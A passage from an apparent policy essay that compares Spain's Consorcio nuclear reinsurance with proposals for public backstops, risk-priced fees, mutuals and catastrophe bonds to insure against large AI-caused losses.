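Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurers' associations, has opposed compulsory insurance for AI. It argues that the uses of AI are too varied for a single requirement, that insurers have too few claims to base prices on, and that compulsory cover would make it harder to tailor policies to each customer. The first argument is a reason not to require insurance for all AI systems, but a much weaker reason not to require it for a narrow class such as delivery robots. Spain has made insurance compulsory for only some battery-powered wheeled vehicles.

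The shortage of claims data is harder to answer. Compulsory insurance would eventually produce the data, but someone has to carry the risk until then. The Consorcio does this for cars by insuring drivers whom private companies refuse. A similar arrangement for AI would require the state to cover systems that insurers consider too dangerous or too poorly understood to price. In some cases, the insurers' refusal would be a good reason not to deploy the system.

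## Nuclear reinsurance and public backstops for AI catastrophes

Spanish nuclear operators must insure against the harm an accident could do to other people. Private insurers can't supply all of that cover, so the Consorcio reinsures the rest. Of the Consorcio's three roles, this is the closest to what AI policy researchers mean by a public backstop.

### How the Consorcio reinsures nuclear operators

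The Consorcio's nuclear role goes back to a 1964 nuclear energy law. BOE's *Real Decreto 731/1987, de 15 de mayo* (1987), since repealed, listed covering and reinsuring nuclear risks among the Consorcio's functions. The present arrangement dates from January 2022, when a new liability law raised operators' minimum cover from €700 million to €1.2 billion. The law also gave victims 30 years instead of ten to claim for injuries and removed operators' exemption for accidents caused by exceptional natural disasters.

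Private insurers cover these risks through a pool called Aseguradores de Riesgos Nucleares (ARN). The pool told the Consorcio that the market could not cover two parts of the new liability. One was injury claims made more than ten years after an accident, which matter because radiation can cause cancers that take decades to appear. The other was the Ascó site in Catalonia, where one accident could trigger the separate policies of two reactors. BOE's *Orden ETD/374/2022, de 25 de abril* (2022) made the Consorcio the reinsurer of both.

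Suppose that, under those terms, an accident at one Ascó reactor caused €1.1 billion of damage in the first ten years, and the insurers had passed on to the Consorcio the most the order allowed, €300 million per policy. The private insurers would pay the first €900 million and the Consorcio the next €200 million. The Consorcio would then have €100 million left under the €1.2 billion limit to pay injury claims made in years 11 to 30. If those claims came to €150 million, the policy would fall €50 million short. After a worse accident, the first decade's claims could leave nothing for later victims.

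The order does not specify who pays above €1.2 billion. Under the Brussels Convention, a treaty that adds public money to the operator's cover, the member states would jointly raise the total to €1.5 billion. Beyond that, victims would depend on what the state chose to give.

The Consorcio charges 3% of the insurers' own premium to cover the late injury claims. For Ascó, the 2022 order set the price at 0.1% of the amount reinsured, or €300,000 a year for a €300 million layer. Ignoring interest and costs, the Consorcio breaks even at that price only if accidents use up the layer no more than once in 1,000 years.

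The order of 27 November 2026 added court costs, legal defence and interest on the late injury claims, Inese reported. The plant operators had asked for wider guarantees, and ARN again said the market could not provide them after the tenth year. The Consorcio will pay these costs only from what remains of the policy's limit, and it charges 3% of the premium for that part of the policy. The change applies to insurance that began on or after 1 January 2026.

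The new order also adapts the scheme to current law, which lets the two Ascó reactors share one policy and one limit. If they do, cover for an accident that damaged both would be €1.2 billion instead of €2.4 billion. That makes the risk easier to insure but leaves less money to compensate potential victims. Private capacity may also grow a little, since ARN's members have approved the entry of another insurer, according to Inese's *MSIG Europe se incorporará como socio a Aseguradores de Riesgos Nucleares* (2026).

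An AI scheme could divide claims by time in the same way, with a public reinsurer taking the late claims and the market taking the early ones. If an AI-designed drug turned out to cause cancer 15 years later, the developer might no longer exist, and few insurers would want to hold capital for that long. However, the Consorcio only fills gaps within the operator's limit. The AI proposals would also have the government cover losses above any such limit, and those losses could be far larger.

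### Price-Anderson as the model for AI

The main proposals for an AI backstop draw on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that the government insure AI developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, now works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents. He is also the corresponding author of a longer report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., July 2026), which sets out how private insurers could cover ordinary AI losses and what would be needed to cover losses too large for them. Its 37 authors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not every author endorses every claim.

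The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, then made a similar case to Congress in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS recommends a backstop and cites Price-Anderson and the British and American terrorism insurance schemes as precedents, but not the Consorcio. Trout's 2024 paper does not mention the Consorcio either, and the chapter on AI catastrophes by Trout and colleagues also relies on American examples.

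They describe Price-Anderson as having three layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. For AI losses of various sizes, the same layers would divide the bill like this:

| Total loss | Private insurers | Industry pool | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $0 |
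| $20 billion | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | $6.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | $86.5 billion |

Under Price-Anderson, the nuclear industry and its insurers would pay about two thirds of a $20 billion loss. If a body financed like the Consorcio's flood cover had to pay instead, ordinary policyholders would bear the whole loss, which would be more than twice the Consorcio's reserve. Price-Anderson therefore largely avoids the objection that victims pay for a risk that companies create. This advantage shrinks as losses grow, and taxpayers would bear more than 86% of a $100 billion loss.

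The last layer is also less certain than it appears in the table. The Act caps the industry's liability at the first two layers and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims beyond that. An AI law could commit the government more firmly to compensating victims, but the government would then take on unlimited liability for a technology when nobody can price the risk of its worst failures.

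The industry layer may be harder to copy. Nuclear operators pay most of it after an accident, and the cost is bearable because many reactors share it. If five AI developers had to find $13 billion, each would owe $2.6 billion on average. They might also have to pay just as they were all losing customers and investors. Trout and colleagues expect an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island accident to hurt every leading company. Collecting some of the money in advance, as the Consorcio does through its reserve, would reduce that danger.

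Even the first layer would be hard to provide at present. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $50 million per customer and that OpenAI has reportedly been able to get only about $300 million of cover. More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

According to CSIS, the July report sketches an AI scheme with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But in their chapter on catastrophes, Trout and colleagues give the $500 million as a figure for nuclear power and don't specify the proportions for AI. Nobody has yet shown that the nuclear amounts would suit AI.

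### When to build a backstop

Trout and colleagues want the arrangements in place before a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover. Lenders had made insurance a condition of their loans, so building projects stopped and airlines could not fly until the government stepped in. The report puts the total economic loss at about $150 billion, including $56 billion from deaths and property damage. A sudden withdrawal of AI cover could likewise turn one company's accident into a wider slump.

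CSIS proposes preparing the backstop now but introducing it in stages, after the government has built a database of AI incidents and worked out which losses insurers won't cover. It also recommends that the law define the trigger in advance by specifying the type of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who certifies the event. It cites as a warning the dispute over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, in which the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. The Consorcio avoids some of this trouble because a regulation, rather than each insurer's contract, defines the perils it covers.

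The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI can be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, a backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out.

A government promise to absorb the worst losses is valuable to a company even in years without a disaster, and it can create moral hazard. CSIS acknowledges this problem in the American terrorism insurance scheme, citing the July report, which describes that scheme as a subsidy.

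The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks because few of the people making these arguments are disinterested, though that does not make the arguments wrong. AIUC would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance. Fathom, a non-profit organisation, sponsored the CSIS project and developed the idea of licensed AI auditors that CSIS recommends, and one of its staff is an author of the July report.

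### Charging developers for their own risk

Governments already give AI developers a kind of free insurance, since any government would have to step in if an AI accident wrecked part of the economy, and developers know this. Trout argues that a formal scheme can therefore reduce moral hazard if developers pay in advance and pay more when the risk is higher.

Existing schemes do a poor job of matching charges to risk. The Consorcio's flat surcharge ignores location, and its 3% nuclear charge reflects risk only as far as the insurers' own premiums do. The US government used to calculate nuclear indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed amount, so the operator of a finished plant could not lower its fee by running it more safely.

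Trout proposes a compulsory fee for each training run above a threshold of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a regular survey of experts would estimate how likely they were. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in 10,000, the expected harm would be:

$1 trillion × 0.0001 = $100 million

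The developer would pay a fee based on that amount. The experts would include the developers, who know most about their own systems and could reveal how risky those systems are without disclosing how they work.

Nobody can check such estimates before a disaster happens, so Trout relies on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

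For example, suppose 30% of the experts say that the chance of a disaster is above one in 1,000, although the group had predicted that only 20% would. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

- above one in 1,000: ln(30/20) = 0.41
- one in 1,000 or below: ln(70/80) = −0.13

The experts who gave the high estimate earn more, even though they are in the minority. Experts can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people tend to take their own opinion as a sign that others share it. An expert who is privately worried expects more colleagues to be worried than the rest of the group does, so to that expert, the worried answer seems the most likely to be more common than the group predicted.

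This works only if each expert expects most of the others to be honest. Developers have a reason to play down the risk, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout would pay them much larger bonuses for honest answers, or ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. He would also include far more independent experts than developers, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers.

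If a developer's answers about itself are ignored, it could still gain by exaggerating the danger of AI to raise its rivals' fees. The bonus would have to be large enough to outweigh that gain. Trout also suggests asking about any AI trained with a given amount of computing power. Unless the survey also asked about particular companies, a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one with a model of the same size.

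More basically, even honest experts can be wrong. The method can reveal what they believe, but they have had no comparable disasters from which to learn how often one occurs. Trout says the few existing studies fit the theory but the method needs more tests. Until it has been tested further, a regulator might do better to combine the survey with inspections and technical evaluations than to set the fee by the survey alone.

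Trout would spend the fees on public programmes related to AI, including safety research, rather than build up a reserve for victims. He also describes the scheme as a tax on the harm that developers may impose on others. He suggests sharing out the research money through quadratic financing, which favours projects with many backers. The formula adds up the square roots of the private contributions and squares the result to give a project's total funding. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If the only contribution were $4 million from one developer, the government would add nothing.

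Spending the fees on prevention may save more people than keeping them in reserve. But the government would then have to compensate victims of an accident from taxes or borrowing, whereas the Consorcio could pay for the Valencia floods from money it had already collected.

### Developers' mutuals and catastrophe bonds

The July report suggests that leading AI companies could insure each other through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each member would lose money if another had an accident, so members would have reason to inspect one another and pay for safety research that none would fund alone. The precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which American nuclear operators own. Macanás Vicente's proposal also includes a fund that developers would own jointly.

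A mutual would know more about the technology than a government agency, and it could refuse to cover a reckless member. But NEIL mainly insures operators against damage to their own plants and the cost of shutdowns, so its success is weaker evidence that a mutual could compensate members of the public. An AI mutual would also have few members, all exposed to similar failures, and they might inspect one another leniently to avoid strict inspections themselves. Trout and colleagues see a mutual as one layer among several, supported by conventional insurers and reinsurers.

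Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside investors. An investor might put $100 million into a trust and earn high interest for several years. If a specified disaster occurred, the trust would pay claims with the money, and the investor would lose some or all of it. Because the trust holds the money from the start, the investor's bankruptcy wouldn't put victims' payments at risk. That security is expensive, and such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

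Some researchers also hope that the bonds' prices would show how likely investors think an AI disaster is. Trout and colleagues doubt that this would replace expert assessment, because outsiders know much less about frontier models than developers do. Investors would probably want an audit before buying the bonds. The trigger would also need to be defined as precisely as CSIS wants for a public backstop.

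Changing liability law could put more pressure on developers without creating a fund. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that nearly became catastrophes, so that companies would pay for the larger risk while they still could. That same year, Trout objected that juries would have to guess at the larger risk and that developers might spend more on lawyers than on safety. He would instead make developers strictly and exclusively liable, so that everyone knows in advance whom victims can sue. Weil later joined him as an author of the July report, which sets out both positions on punitive damages.

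### Losses beyond any fund

All of these schemes are limited in how much they can pay. Trout and colleagues estimate the direct health costs of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion, some 740 times the first two Price-Anderson layers combined. If AI helped someone cause a pandemic on that scale, the government could pay compensation only by borrowing or by raising taxes, largely on the people who had been harmed.

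No fund can compensate for a loss that destroys the fund or the people it was meant to pay. After human extinction, for example, neither a developer nor a government could pay, and nobody could receive the money. Catastrophe bonds would not give a useful warning of extinction either, because investors have no reason to demand extra interest for a disaster that would make money worthless.

Trout's fee could still influence a developer in that case, because the developer would pay it before the training run. Trout and colleagues suggest that insuring smaller disasters with the same causes might help prevent the largest ones. Both ideas depend on charging enough to change what companies build. A developer that expected a run to earn $10 billion would be unlikely to cancel it over a $100 million fee, so some systems might need a ban or a safety requirement instead of a fee.
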